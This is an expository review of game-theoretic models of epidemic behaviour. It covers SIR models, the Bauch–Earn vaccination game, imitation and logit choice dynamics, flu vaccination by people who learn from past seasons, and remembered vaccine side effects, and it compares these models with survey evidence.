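# Fatigue, memory and social influence in game-theoretic models of epidemic behaviour

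## The basic two-action game and where it can be extended

Game-theoretic epidemic models describe how an infectious disease spreads through a population whose members decide for themselves whether to take precautions. In the simplest, a two-action game, each person chooses between two options, such as vaccinating or not, or distancing or not, by comparing their payoffs. An option's payoff is its net benefit to that person, real or perceived. Payoffs depend on how common infection is, which in turn depends on how many people took precautions earlier, so modellers have to solve for the disease and the behaviour together. Their main interest is compliance, the share of people who take the protective action.

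The disease component of these models is about a century old. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (Wang, Bauch and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field, traces it to Ronald Ross and Anderson McKendrick, who treated infection as a collision between an infected particle and a susceptible one. The behavioural component is much newer, and the game that most later work builds on dates from 2004. In that game, people only weigh the risk of a vaccine against the risk of a disease. They do not tire of precautions or remember earlier outbreaks, and other people matter to them only as possible sources of infection.

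### The disease: SIR, SIS and critical coverage

The SIR model sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, with S, I and R for their shares. I is the prevalence. Over a single outbreak, short enough to ignore births and deaths, the shares change as follows:

dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − γI

The transmission rate β combines a person's number of daily contacts with the chance that contact with an infected person passes the disease on. An infection lasts 1/γ on average, where γ is the recovery rate. Recovered people stay immune.

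The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. Here it equals β/γ, and the second equation becomes dI/dt = γI(R0S − 1). Prevalence therefore rises as long as S is above 1/R0, peaks when S reaches that value, and then falls. With R0 = 2, close to estimates for the 1918 influenza, the peak comes when half the population is no longer susceptible, and the outbreak eventually infects about 80% of people. S can only fall in these equations, so prevalence peaks only once. A second wave requires an addition to the model, such as a change in behaviour that pushes β back up.

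Models of diseases that persist for decades need to include births and deaths. If both occur at rate μ, then dS/dt = μ(1 − S) − βSI and dI/dt = βSI − (γ + μ)I, with R0 now equal to β/(γ + μ). When R0 exceeds 1, the infection settles at a steady level where the susceptible share is 1/R0.

Modellers use the SIS model for infections that leave no immunity, so people return to the susceptible group when they recover. Without births and deaths, the model reduces to a single equation, dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI. Prevalence settles at 1 − 1/R0 if R0 is above 1 and at zero otherwise.

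Vaccinating a share p of the population with a perfect vaccine cuts the average number of people a first case infects from R0 to R0(1 − p). An epidemic cannot start once this falls below 1, which happens when p exceeds the critical coverage:

critical coverage = 1 − 1/R0

For R0 = 10, the critical coverage is 90%. Wang and colleagues give 93.3% for measles in pre-vaccination England and Wales, where R0 was about 15. The remaining people are safe without a vaccine because there are too few susceptible people to keep a chain of infection going.

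### The vaccination game of Bauch and Earn

Voluntary vaccination is a game because each person's best choice depends on what others choose. In *Vaccination and the theory of games*, Bauch and Earn (2004) studied parents deciding whether to vaccinate a newborn against a childhood disease such as measles or pertussis. If enough other children are immune, even a slight risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk from the disease.

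Two quantities drive the decision. One is the relative vaccine risk r: the perceived risk of serious harm from the vaccine divided by the perceived risk of serious harm from an infection. A parent with r = 0.1 thinks the vaccine a tenth as dangerous as catching the disease. The other is π(p), the probability that an unvaccinated child eventually catches the disease when coverage is p. If infection costs 1 unit, a parent who vaccinates with probability P can expect the payoff

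E = −rP − π(p)(1 − P)

as Balabanova and Duong (2024) write it in *Adaptive dynamics for individual payoff game-theoretic models of vaccination*.

The infection risk comes straight out of the SIR model with births and deaths. Unvaccinated newborns enter the susceptible group at rate μ(1 − p). Some leave it by catching the disease, and the rest die of other causes without ever having caught it, at rate μS. At the steady state S is 1/R0, so the share who escape for life is 1/(R0(1 − p)), and

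π(p) = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p))

This falls as coverage rises and reaches zero exactly at the critical coverage.

If π(p) is larger than r, every parent does better by vaccinating, and coverage goes up. If it is smaller, every parent does better by abstaining. Coverage can rest only where the two risks are equal. That point is the Nash equilibrium, a pattern of choices from which no single person gains by deviating. Setting π(p) = r and solving gives

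p* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

provided r is below 1 − 1/R0. Above that value nobody vaccinates, since the vaccine then looks worse than living unvaccinated in a population with no vaccination at all.

If R0 = 10, the critical coverage is 90%. The equilibrium coverage is 1 − 1/9, or 88.9%, when r = 0.1, and 1 − 1/5, or 80%, when r = 0.5. Both are below the critical level, so the disease persists. Its steady-state prevalence is proportional to the gap between actual and critical coverage, which puts it at about 1% of its pre-vaccine level in the first case and 11% in the second. Coverage reaches 90% only if r = 0, meaning that parents believe the vaccine is perfectly safe.

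The reason is free-riding, which means benefiting from other people's vaccination without being vaccinated. Suppose r = 0.5 and coverage is 90%. An unvaccinated child then faces no infection risk, so a parent who declines the vaccine avoids a loss of 0.5 units. Parents would keep declining until coverage fell to 80%, where the infection risk for an unvaccinated child is also 0.5. Every child's expected loss is then 0.5, vaccinated or not. If a lottery had picked 90% of newborns for vaccination, the disease would have died out and the average loss would have been 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The equilibrium is therefore worse for the average child, but no parent can improve on it alone.

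Vaccination coverage falls in much the same way whether parents knowingly exploit herd immunity or have simply stopped worrying about the disease. Wang and colleagues point out that parents who have never seen a child in hospital with measles will tend to underrate the disease, and that vaccination is why such cases are now rarely seen.

How far a change in r moves coverage depends on R0:

| R0 | Critical coverage | p* at r = 0.1 | p* at r = 0.5 | p* at r = 0.9 | p* at r = 0.95 |
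|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 88.9% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 93.3% | 92.6% | 86.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

Bauch and Earn concluded that a rise in perceived vaccine risk tends to cause larger declines in uptake for diseases with more secondary infections. The table shows this pattern for a scare severe enough to stop vaccination altogether. At r = 0.95, coverage falls by 92.6 points for the disease with R0 = 15 and by 44.4 points for the one with R0 = 2. The formula gives the opposite order for a milder scare. When r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage falls by six points for the highly infectious disease, and vaccination against the other stops.

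They also found that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even when perceived risk comes down again. This is partly because the payoff advantage of vaccinating shrinks as coverage recovers, leaving the least incentive for the last few percentage points. With R0 = 10 and r back at 0.1, the advantage is 0.8 when nobody vaccinates, 0.4 when coverage is back at 80%, and only 0.1 at 87.5%.

The game makes the strong assumptions that every parent has the same information, knows the SIR model well enough to compute a lifetime infection risk, and faces a disease that has already reached its steady state. It is also static, so it gives the equilibrium coverage p* but doesn't describe how or how quickly coverage reaches it.

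### From an equilibrium to a process: imitation and logit choice

Modellers make the game dynamic by adding a revision rule, which specifies how people change their choices when payoffs change. Two such rules are common in the literature.

Imitation dynamics is the older of them in this field. Chris Bauch introduced it into vaccination models in 2005. Parents meet other parents at random. When two with different choices meet, one may copy the other, at a rate that grows with the payoff advantage of the other action. If x is the share of parents who favour vaccination, meetings between the two camps occur in proportion to x(1 − x), and

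dx/dt = κx(1 − x)ΔE

where ΔE is the payoff of vaccinating minus the payoff of not vaccinating and κ sets the speed of copying. Bauch also dropped the lifetime infection risk. Parents in this model are myopic players, who compare present payoffs only and do not plan ahead. They judge their chance of infection from current prevalence, so ΔE = rI·mI − rV, with rI the perceived harm from an infection, rV the perceived harm from the vaccine, and m a factor that turns prevalence I into a perceived chance of infection.

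Coverage stops changing when ΔE is zero, or when x is 0 or 1 and there is nobody left to copy. Universal vaccination is unstable because ΔE equals −rV when there is no disease, so a few refusers can start a drift away from the vaccine. Wang and colleagues report that when coverage responds quickly (large κ), the steady state can give way to permanent oscillation, with parents rushing to vaccinate during an epidemic and abandoning the vaccine once it has passed. The factor x(1 − x) also makes change slow near unanimity. For the same payoff difference, coverage moves about 25 times more slowly at x = 0.99 than at x = 0.5.

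Logit choice drops the copying and keeps the comparison of payoffs, but lets people get it wrong. A person takes the protective action with probability

1/(1 + exp(−λΔE))

where λ measures how sensitive the choice is to payoffs. At λ = 0 people toss a coin. As λ grows they approach the perfect calculators of the basic game. With λ = 10 and an advantage of 0.1 for vaccinating, 73% vaccinate. The case for such a rule is partly empirical: Chang, Piraveenan and colleagues (2019), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of Infectious Disease Dynamics and Intervention Methods*, note that players in experiments deviate substantially from Nash equilibrium, and they put this down to missing information and to limits on time and mental capacity.

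Noise of this kind changes predicted compliance even without fatigue or memory. When logit choice is added to the Bauch–Earn game with R0 = 10 and λ = 10, the coverage at which the probability of vaccinating equals the coverage itself is 86.1% at r = 0.1 and 74.5% at r = 0.5, compared with 88.9% and 80% without noise. Imitation does not shift the equilibrium in this way, because wherever coverage settles between 0 and 1, the two payoffs are equal, as they are at a Nash equilibrium. Copying affects only the path coverage takes and whether it settles at all. However, a population in which nobody vaccinates will never start through imitation, whereas under logit choice a few people always try the less popular option.

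### Distancing, where the choice recurs

Unlike vaccination, distancing is reversible, and a person may reconsider it every day. Reluga (2010), in *Game Theory of Social Distancing in Response to an Epidemic*, worked out what self-interested people would do under those conditions in a single SIR outbreak, with or without a vaccine due at a known date.

Strictly, his players choose a level and not one of two actions. Each decides how much to invest in distancing at every moment, and the investment lowers that person's risk of infection with diminishing returns. It pays to go on investing until the last unit spent saves one unit of expected infection cost. The two-action version of the same reasoning is easy to write down. Let distancing cost c per day and reduce the daily infection risk from βI to qβI, with q below 1. Then a susceptible person distances when

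(1 − q)βI·L > c

where L is what the person loses by catching the disease today instead of staying susceptible. L is smaller than the full cost of the illness, because somebody who escapes today may still catch it next month. A vaccine on the way raises L, since whoever holds out until it arrives escapes for good. So Reluga's players are not myopic: to know L they have to foresee the rest of the epidemic, including everybody else's distancing.

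Because prevalence is on the left of that inequality, behaviour changes over the course of the epidemic. Early on, when I is tiny, nobody distances and the epidemic runs exactly as in the plain SIR model. Distancing begins once prevalence is high enough to justify the cost, lowers the peak, prolongs the epidemic, and stops near the end. Reluga found that individuals benefit most when R0 is around 2. Without a vaccine or some other intervention, the best strategy never recovers more than 30% of the cost of infection. If distancing is inefficient enough, it is not worthwhile however infectious the disease is. An efficiency of 20, in his units, means that complete isolation costs at least 5% of the cost of an infection per disease generation (the time from one round of cases to the next), so isolating for more than 20 generations would cost more than being infected.

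In this model, people comply less as the risk falls, even though their costs and preferences stay fixed. A decline in distancing late in an epidemic is therefore not enough to show fatigue. That would require evidence that people distance less at the same level of risk.

### Where fatigue, memory and social influence enter

The basic game can also underpredict vaccination. If people perceive any risk from the vaccine, the game's equilibrium lies below the critical coverage. Yet Wang and colleagues observe that western countries, including some where vaccination is voluntary, have kept coverage against polio and diphtheria high enough for lasting local elimination. Coverage there must therefore depend on something besides infection risk and vaccine risk.

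A modeller can add fatigue, memory or social influence to a two-action game in three places. The first is the payoff, which is what a person gains or loses from each action. The second is the information, which is the figures for prevalence or side effects that the person uses to compare the actions. The third is the revision rule, which turns the comparison into a choice. Chang and colleagues sort the literature along related lines, by whether people play once or repeatedly during an epidemic and by whether they judge from their own experience or copy others.

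Fatigue is a rise in the cost of protective behaviour caused by past protective behaviour, so it belongs in the payoff. The fixed cost c in the distancing inequality becomes a cost that rises the more a person has distanced and, in some models, falls again with rest. Two people facing the same prevalence can then choose differently because one of them has been careful for longer. Fatigue in this sense matters little in a game that people play once, such as vaccinating a newborn, because it builds up through repeated effort.

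Memory is the weight people give to past outcomes, such as infections, epidemics or side effects, when making a present choice. It usually enters models as information, so the payoffs for illness and vaccination need not change. People respond to a weighted average M of past prevalence instead of current prevalence, where an outcome from a time s ago has a weight proportional to exp(−s/T) and T is the length of memory. With T at four months, an epidemic four months ago counts 37% as much as a current one. This delay alone can keep a disease cycling. Wang and colleagues describe a measles-like example with a four-month memory in which coverage climbs to 96% when the disease seems threatening but averages less than 80% over the long run, below the critical 93%. Memory can also enter the revision rule, when people who face the same decision every year lean towards whatever served them well in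 earlier seasons.

Social influence covers any effect of other people's actions or approval on a person's choice, apart from their effect on infection risk. The basic game already includes that effect, since each additional vaccinated neighbour makes vaccination less worthwhile. Social influence often has the opposite effect, encouraging people to do whatever the majority does, so a model with both must specify which is stronger at a given coverage.

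Social influence can enter the game in two places. Imitation dynamics puts it in the revision rule, so people copy others but the payoffs stay the same. The alternative is to put it in the payoff, by rewarding people for agreeing with those around them. A common form adds δ(2x − 1) to the advantage of vaccinating, where δ is the strength of social pressure and x is the share who vaccinate. The term is positive when vaccinators are the majority and negative when they are the minority. Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms (a person's perception of what others do) from injunctive norms (a perception of what others approve of), but in this formula x stands in for both. Unlike copying, this term changes the point at which the two actions are equally attractive, and therefore the coverage at which the population settles.

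## Flu vaccination by people who learn from past seasons

Parents decide once whether to vaccinate a child against measles, but a flu vaccine protects for only about a season, so people must decide again every autumn. By then they know whether they were vaccinated the year before and whether they caught flu. *Can Influenza Epidemics Be Prevented by Voluntary Vaccination?* (Vardavas, Breban and Blower, 2007) models people who decide from that kind of memory. They learn by trial and error instead of calculating risks as in the Bauch–Earn game, and the predicted pattern of compliance is very different. Coverage climbs slowly towards the critical level for decades and collapses soon after reaching it.

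The model is an inductive reasoning game, in which people use past outcomes to predict what others will do. In *Inductive Reasoning Games as Influenza Vaccination Models*, Breban, Vardavas and Blower trace these games to the El Farol bar problem of 1994. Every week a group of people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is worth visiting only if attendance stays below a threshold. Nobody knows the attendance in advance, and a forecast that everybody shares will be wrong, because if they all expect an empty bar, they will all go. Minority games apply the same idea to financial markets, where a seller does well when most other traders are buying.

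In the flu version, vaccinating corresponds to going to the bar, and the critical coverage corresponds to the crowding threshold. An important difference is that people who stay at home always regret missing an uncrowded bar, whereas people who skip the vaccine in a year of low coverage may still escape flu and conclude that they were right to skip it.

### Scoring last season's choice

The vaccine in the model gives complete protection for one season and carries no risk, real or perceived. People want to avoid flu, preferably without having to vaccinate, and they do not tell each other what they have decided. Each person carries an experience variable V, a running score of how often vaccination has proved worthwhile. At the end of a season,

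V becomes sV + 1 if vaccination helped or would have helped, and sV otherwise.

Vaccinated people decide that the vaccine helped if there was an epidemic and that it was unnecessary if there wasn't. Among unvaccinated people, only those who caught flu decide that it would have helped. The memory parameter s, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of older seasons. At s = 0.7, a season loses half its weight in 1.9 years.

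V has to become a probability. A person for whom vaccination was worthwhile in each of k seasons would have a score of 1 + s + s² and so on, which adds up to (1 − sᵏ)/(1 − s). Dividing V by this maximum gives a number between 0 and 1. The probability w of vaccinating next season is then

new w = (1 − ε) × old w + ε × V/(maximum V)

where ε is adaptability, the degree to which people act on what they remember. Somebody with perfect memory and an ε of 0.1 would close only a tenth of the gap between habit and experience each year. The main simulations set ε to 1. Once a few seasons have passed, the rule at s = 0.7 is then very simple: w becomes 0.7w + 0.3 after a season that counts in favour of vaccination, and 0.7w after any other.

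The last part of the model is the risk of infection. An unvaccinated person's chance of catching flu falls linearly as vaccination coverage rises, from 0.8 when nobody vaccinates to zero at a critical coverage of 0.6, which corresponds to an R0 of 2.5. This closely approximates the result of an SIR model.

### Why coverage collapses

Vardavas and colleagues simulated 100,000 people with these values. Coverage rose slowly towards 60%, passed it about once every 35 years, then fell abruptly and began rising again.

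Coverage climbs slowly because the increase depends on people catching flu. Below the critical level, an epidemic occurs every season, so all vaccinated people give the vaccine full credit, as do unvaccinated people who fell ill. In the averaged version of the model that Breban and colleagues derived, coverage rises each year by (1 − s) times the share of the population infected that season, or 30% of that share at s = 0.7. As coverage approaches 60%, fewer people fall ill, so the rise almost stops.

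Eventually chance variation in people's choices takes coverage just past 60%, and there is no epidemic. The vaccinated conclude that they need not have bothered, and the unvaccinated, who all stayed well, conclude the same. Nobody's V gains a point. Every probability of vaccinating shrinks to 0.7 of its value, so coverage falls from about 60% to 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. Each unvaccinated person then has a 24% chance of catching flu, and since 58% of people are unvaccinated, about 14% of the population falls ill. The averaged equation gives the recovery:

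| Seasons since the collapse | Coverage | Share of population infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 13.9% |
| 1 | 46.2% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 49.2% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 54.3% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 57.9% | 1.2% |

Late in the recovery, the gap between coverage and the critical level shrinks by 16% a year, which by itself would never close it. Coverage crosses the critical level only when the gap is as small as the random variation in how many people vaccinate. From this, Breban and colleagues estimate the time between collapses as log(0.6N)/(2 log(1/0.84)), where N is the number of people deciding whether to vaccinate. For 100,000 people the estimate is about 32 years, close to the simulated 35. Starting from high coverage does not help, because if everybody vaccinated one year, coverage would fall to 70% the next year and 49% the year after.

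The virus in these simulations never changes, so R0 is the same in mild and severe years. Vardavas and colleagues conclude that people's decisions alone could produce flu's year-to-year variation in severity and its occasional very bad seasons.

The population also splits into habitual vaccinators and habitual refusers, although everybody has the same memory and adaptability. When coverage is just below the critical level, an epidemic occurs, but people tend to conclude that they chose correctly whether or not they vaccinated. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of vaccinating. If she vaccinates, she credits the vaccine with protecting her, and her probability of vaccinating next season rises to 65%. If she doesn't, she will probably stay well, and it drops to 35%. After a few years, almost everyone's probability is close to 0 or 1, depending on their luck in the early seasons. Coverage then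 rises slowly as the few refusers who catch flu become more likely to vaccinate. It collapses after a season with no epidemic, because people who were certain to vaccinate become only 70% likely to.

### Why a risk-free vaccine is not enough

In the Bauch–Earn game, coverage reaches the critical level and stays there if the vaccine is perfectly safe. Vardavas and colleagues get a different result for an equally safe vaccine. They attribute the difference to people deciding every year, which lets them draw on memory and change their minds.

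That is only part of the explanation. The vaccine in the model carries no risk, but there is a hidden disincentive, because people would rather not vaccinate and they count a season without an epidemic against doing so. In the one-off game, a small disincentive only holds coverage slightly below the critical level. Among people who learn from past seasons, coverage collapses because their opinion of the vaccine changes abruptly. At 59.9% coverage there is still an epidemic, though hardly anybody catches flu, and all vaccinated people give the vaccine full credit for protecting them. At 60% there is no epidemic, so they give it no credit and all change their minds in the same year.

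*Health Newscasts for Increasing Influenza Vaccination Coverage* (Breban, 2011) models people who learn more about a flu season than whether there was an epidemic. In this version, vaccinated people give vaccination partial credit. If the news reports incidence, the share of unvaccinated people who caught flu, the credit equals that share. If it reports coverage, the credit equals the share of people who did not vaccinate. Breban proved that no news can keep coverage at or above the critical level year after year if vaccinated people are less than fully satisfied in seasons without an epidemic. But partial credit can make coverage settle below the critical level, without collapses.

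With the infection risks of the original simulation, his equations give a steady coverage of only 34% when the news reports incidence and 40% when it reports coverage. When the news reports both, coverage is 42% if people use the information to avoid risk and 33% if they use it to judge when they can safely free-ride. Coverage in the worst year of the original cycle was 42%. Reporting incidence would therefore replace an epidemic that infects 14% of people once in a generation with one that infects about 23% every year. Coverage is lower because vaccinated people who used to give full credit after every epidemic, however small, now give only partial credit.

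Breban's criterion for success is a steady level above the low point of the original cycle, which is s times the critical coverage. Reports of incidence meet this criterion only if s is below 0.57, which means a shorter memory than in the original simulation. His suggestion that news could have the same effect as free vaccines therefore depends on how people respond to the news. He notes that if people were more worried, the credit they give might rise faster than incidence, which would raise the steady level.

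### Free years, families and long-lasting vaccines

Vardavas and colleagues tested two incentives. The first gives people who pay for one vaccination free ones for a set number of following years. Participants take every free dose but still judge whether they needed it, and they use those judgements when deciding whether to pay again. With three free years, epidemics became more frequent but much milder. With fifteen, severe epidemics became more common than with no incentive, occurring roughly once every fifteen years.

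Memory explains the difference. Someone who was certain to vaccinate and then sees four seasons without an epidemic, one paid and three free, has a 24% chance of paying again (0.7⁴). After sixteen seasons without an epidemic, one paid and fifteen free, the chance is 0.3%. People also join the long programme together, just after a bad epidemic, so their free years run out at the same time. In the short programme, some participants are always leaving, and the few who catch flu soon re-enrol. In *The Vaccinee's Dilemma and Influenza Epidemics*, a preprint of the same work, Vardavas, Breban and Blower add that fifteen free years prevented epidemics in most seasons but still left more people infected on average than no programme.

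A commitment can also be too short. Breban and colleagues calculated that, with these parameters, average coverage still approaches the critical level after one or two free years, and chance can then make it collapse. At least three free years are needed to produce a six-year cycle that small random variations do not disturb. This minimum depends on how long people remember flu, which a health service would need to know before choosing the length of the offer. Vardavas and colleagues found that such programmes can work very well when people have long memories and adapt readily.

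Under the second incentive, if the head of a family pays for one dose, the rest of the family is vaccinated for free. The head then counts infections among the whole family. This incentive made severe epidemics more frequent. Average behaviour is unchanged, but fewer people decide independently, so coverage varies more by chance and crosses the critical level sooner. For families of eight, the formula for the time between collapses gives about 26 years instead of 32.

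A vaccine that protects for several years has much the same effect as a series of free doses. In *A universal long-term flu vaccine may not prevent severe epidemics* (2010), the same three researchers found that three to four years of protection led to small, frequent epidemics, while eight to twelve years led to rare, severe ones. They recommended that, if a long-lasting vaccine comes into use, annual campaigns should remind people of the risk.

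### Memory of other things

The collapse depends on what people remember and how long they remember it. *Erratic Flu Vaccination Emerges from Short-Sighted Behavior in Contact Networks* (Cornforth, Reluga and colleagues, 2011) models people who remember how much flu was around but not their own illnesses. They know how many contacts they have and how risky each contact was in the past, and they vaccinate if their total risk is high enough to justify it. If they look back only one season, coverage can swing between high and low in alternate years, because many people vaccinate after a bad season, which makes the next season mild, and then few people vaccinate. With longer memory, people average over good and bad years, and the swings die away as coverage approaches the Nash equilibrium.

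Wells and Bauch (2012), in *The impact of personal experiences with infection and vaccination on behaviour–incidence dynamics*, also placed people in a contact network, but let them remember both their own infections and the vaccine's apparent failures and complications. Longer memory again made coverage much steadier. It could raise or lower average coverage, depending on whether memories of infection or of vaccine failure dominated. In a conference abstract on the model, Wells and Bauch reported that coverage rose with memory length up to a threshold and then declined.

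Wells and Bauch also allowed people to mistake other winter illnesses for flu. People may then react to an illness unrelated to the epidemic, which weakens the link between flu and behaviour and also steadies coverage. With a vaccine whose protection wanes slowly, coverage in their model was low but stable and infections were very rare, whereas Vardavas and colleagues had predicted severe epidemics for such vaccines. When Wells and Bauch left out the other illnesses, the reassuring result no longer held and the two models agreed again.

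Neighbours in the network also came to make similar choices without copying each other, because they infected each other and so had similar experiences. Similar behaviour among friends is therefore weak evidence of social influence.

### What people do after a season with flu

Actual coverage does not show the predicted cycles. Cornforth and colleagues describe a rapid rise in American flu vaccination in the 1980s and 1990s, followed by a plateau. They found no significant correlation between coverage in one year and coverage up to five years later, but a five-year test could easily miss a 35-year cycle. The plateau is harder to reconcile with the model of Vardavas and colleagues, in which coverage should keep rising until it nears the critical level. Breban puts that level at 50–70% and gives American coverage in 2009–10 as 41%.

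Surveys that follow individuals allow a more direct test. In the model, a habitual refuser who catches flu goes from almost no chance of vaccinating to about 30%. Walsh, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Using a computational cognitive model to simulate...*, followed American adults over five flu seasons. Vardavas was one of the team. Vaccination rates in the last season depended on the season before:

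| Previous season | Vaccinated in the last season |
|---|---|
| Vaccinated, no flu | 92.1% |
| Vaccinated, had flu | 88.4% |
| Not vaccinated, had flu | 34.5% |
| Not vaccinated, no flu | 16.0% |

The increase among unvaccinated people, from 16.0% to 34.5%, is in the direction the model predicts and more than half the predicted size. However, it is probably based on only about forty people, since few of the unvaccinated reported flu. The team's estimate from all seasons together is smaller, equivalent to an increase from 16% to about 22%.

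Gai (2025), in *Relationship between influenza-related experience and current vaccination outcome*, used far more data, over 100,000 observations of American adults from 2006 to 2016. After adjusting for age, income, insurance and health, Gai found that having flu in the previous year was associated with a vaccination rate only about two percentage points higher among people who had not vaccinated, and with practically no difference among those who had. The studies' results may differ partly because they identified flu differently. Walsh and colleagues asked people whether they thought they had had it, whereas Gai used illnesses that survey staff had coded as influenza. What people believe they had is arguably the better measure for a model of decisions.

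Even so, a two-point effect is far too small to drive the cycle. In the season after a collapse, when 14% of the population catches flu, coverage in the model rises by four points. With Gai's estimate, it would rise by 0.3 points.

The severity of the illness may matter more than having had it. *Factors associated with influenza vaccination status of residents of a rural community* surveyed a community in Japan and found that adults who remembered a severe bout of flu had 1.65 times the odds of being vaccinated. *Influenza Vaccination Uptake among the Working Age Population of Japan*, another survey, found no significant link between having had any past infection and intending to vaccinate. The model adds one point to V for every infection, regardless of severity.

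The split into vaccinators and refusers has much better support. In Gai's data, 86.1% of people who vaccinated one year did so again the next, compared with 15.8% of those who had not. If these two rates stayed fixed, coverage would settle at 53% regardless of how much flu circulated. In the model, identical people end up in different groups through luck. But the split in Gai's data need not come from learning, because the vaccinated group was older, in poorer health and better insured, and these differences last from year to year.

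Walsh and colleagues also estimated how memories fade. An experience from two seasons ago had 45% of the weight of last season's, and one from four seasons ago had 20%. With s at 0.7, the figures would be 70% and 34%, so real memories seem to fade faster at first. Their results somewhat support the assumption that people learn mainly from their own history, because a person's own experience of vaccinating and staying well counted slightly more than the same outcome in 24 of their contacts.

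The step that causes the collapse, in which vaccinated people lose interest after a season without flu, has the least supporting evidence. Walsh and colleagues assumed the opposite in their model, where vaccinating and staying well is a reason to vaccinate again, and 92.1% of people with that experience did. But those people had lived through ordinary flu seasons, in which they could credit the vaccine for their good health. Some people do reason as the model assumes. In the interview study *Perspectives on Influenza Vaccination Among COVID-19 Unvaccinated Patients in US Emergency Departments*, a 28-year-old man asked "why would I get a vaccine for something I never caught". But he was explaining why he didn't want the vaccine, and the collapse would happen only if people who vaccinate every year started thinking like him, all in the same autumn.

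## Childhood vaccination when side effects are remembered

Parents choosing a childhood vaccine can't learn from their own earlier seasons, as people do with flu, and most of what they remember happened to other people's children. *Vaccination games and imitation dynamics with memory* (Kyrychko and Blyuss, 2023) models parents who copy each other, as in Bauch's 2005 model, and remember side effects. Bauch treated the vaccine risk as constant, but Kyrychko and Blyuss make it depend on past side effects because these can affect opinion of a vaccine for some time.

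### Vaccine risk as a memory

An illustrative model with these ingredients keeps the SIR equations with births and deaths, vaccinates a share x of newborns, and replaces the constant vaccine risk in the imitation equation:

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(rI·mI − αZ), where Z(t) = ∫ g(s)x(t − s) ds

Z stands for remembered side effects. Side effects are proportional to the number of vaccinations, so x(t − s), the coverage at time t − s, represents the side effects at that time. The constant α is the vaccine risk parents would perceive if everybody had always vaccinated.

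The delay distribution g gives each past moment a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and the integral adds up the weighted contributions from the present (s = 0) backwards. A fixed delay of two years puts all the weight on events exactly two years old, as if parents knew nothing more recent and had forgotten everything earlier. If memory fades gradually, with g(s) = exp(−s/T)/T, the latest events count most and the mean age of a memory is T.

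If coverage has been constant for a long time, parents remember that same coverage whatever the shape of g. Memory therefore doesn't change the level at which coverage can settle, only whether it settles there.

Kyrychko and Blyuss find a disease-free equilibrium, a pure-vaccinator equilibrium in which all parents vaccinate, and an endemic one in which the disease persists. In the illustrative model, universal vaccination is unstable, as it was in Bauch's. The disease-free state has no vaccination either, and a single case can end it if R0 is above 1. At the endemic equilibrium, the two perceived risks are equal. If F is the perceived risk of infection in a population that has never vaccinated, and pc is the critical coverage, this happens at

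x* = pc·F/(F + α·pc)

When R0 = 10, the critical coverage is 90%, but coverage settles at 47% if F equals α, 83% if F is ten times α, and 89% if F is a hundred times α. In *The impact of vaccine side effects on the natural history of immunization*, d'Onofrio, Manfredi and Poletti (2011) came to a similar conclusion using an imitation model in which vaccine risk depends on the incidence of side effects. They found that high coverage requires a huge gap between the perceived risks of disease and vaccination.

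### Why the shape of the memory matters

Suppose that prevalence stays constant and coverage rises slightly above x*. Parents respond to the extra side effects by vaccinating less. For small gaps, the imitation equation reduces to

rate of change of the gap = −B × remembered gap, where B = ακx*(1 − x*)

If parents reacted to current side effects, the gap between coverage and x* would shrink by 63% in a time 1/B. With a delay, they are still reacting to the side effects of earlier, higher coverage when coverage returns to x*, so it continues to fall below x*. Later they react to the remembered period of low coverage, and coverage rises above x*. Faster copying increases B and makes the overshoot worse.

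Whether the swings die out depends on the shape of g, not only on its mean. The table gives the result for memories with a mean age of two years. The adjustment time is 1/B.

| Shape of the memory | Adjustment time below which swings persist |
|---|---|
| Fades gradually from the present | None: swings always die out |
| Builds up over five weeks, then fades | 5 weeks |
| Builds up and fades equally slowly | 6 months |
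| Narrow hump around two years | 13 months |
| Fixed delay of exactly two years | 15 months |

For example, if coverage would otherwise adjust within a year, it oscillates forever with a fixed delay but settles with any of the first three types of memory.

One reason is that a spread-out memory averages over highs and lows. If side effects rise and fall over a ten-year cycle, parents who recall them after a fixed delay remember the full swing, however long the delay. Memory that fades gradually, with a mean of ten years, shrinks the remembered swing to 16% of its size. It also never lags more than a quarter of a cycle behind events, which is too little to keep this simple loop going.

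The second and third rows use a distribution that d'Onofrio and Manfredi (2020), in *The Interplay Between Voluntary Vaccination and Reduction of Risky Behavior*, call the acquisition-fading kernel. Information takes an average time T1 to reach people and then fades over an average time T2, so current events have no weight yet. In the constant-prevalence calculation, swings die out if B is below 1/T1 + 1/T2. Adding more stages of equal length while keeping the total length the same narrows the hump. *How fast is the linear chain trick?* (2020) uses this method to take a vaccination model from fading memory to a fixed delay.

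Kyrychko and Blyuss let prevalence vary in their model, so the disease dynamics also contribute oscillations. They find that the stability of the endemic equilibrium depends on the imitation rate, the mean delay and the distribution of delays. With the same mean, one distribution can lead to a steady level of disease and another to permanent cycles. When several distributions produce cycles, the cycles differ in size and length. A survey that measured only the average time parents remember side effects would therefore not be enough to determine the model's prediction.

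Kyrychko and Blyuss also add a constant public information campaign, and find that the endemic equilibrium then remains stable at longer mean delays. The illustrative model suggests why. Suppose the campaign persuades non-vaccinating parents at a constant rate φ, which adds φ(1 − x) to the imitation equation. The campaign then recruits more parents when coverage is low, because there are more left to persuade, and fewer when it is high. This pulls coverage back towards equilibrium at a rate φ(1 − x*)/x*, without any delay. If that rate is at least B and prevalence is constant, coverage settles however long the memory is. The campaign works without information about current coverage, but it has to continue even when coverage is high and it seems unnecessary.

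### Remembering outbreaks instead

An earlier model gives parents a memory of the disease. d'Onofrio, Manfredi and Salinelli (2007), in *Vaccinating behaviour, information, and the dynamics of SIR vaccine preventable diseases*, summarise what parents know in an information index M, a weighted average of past prevalence. With fading memory,

coverage = p0 + p1(M), and dM/dt = (kI − M)/T

p0 is the share of parents who vaccinate regardless of the news, and p1 is the additional share, which increases with M. The factor k turns prevalence into perceived risk and can represent the proportion of cases that are serious. The function p1 directly describes how parents respond to risk, and they do not copy each other or explicitly compare payoffs. The perceived risk of the vaccine stays constant.

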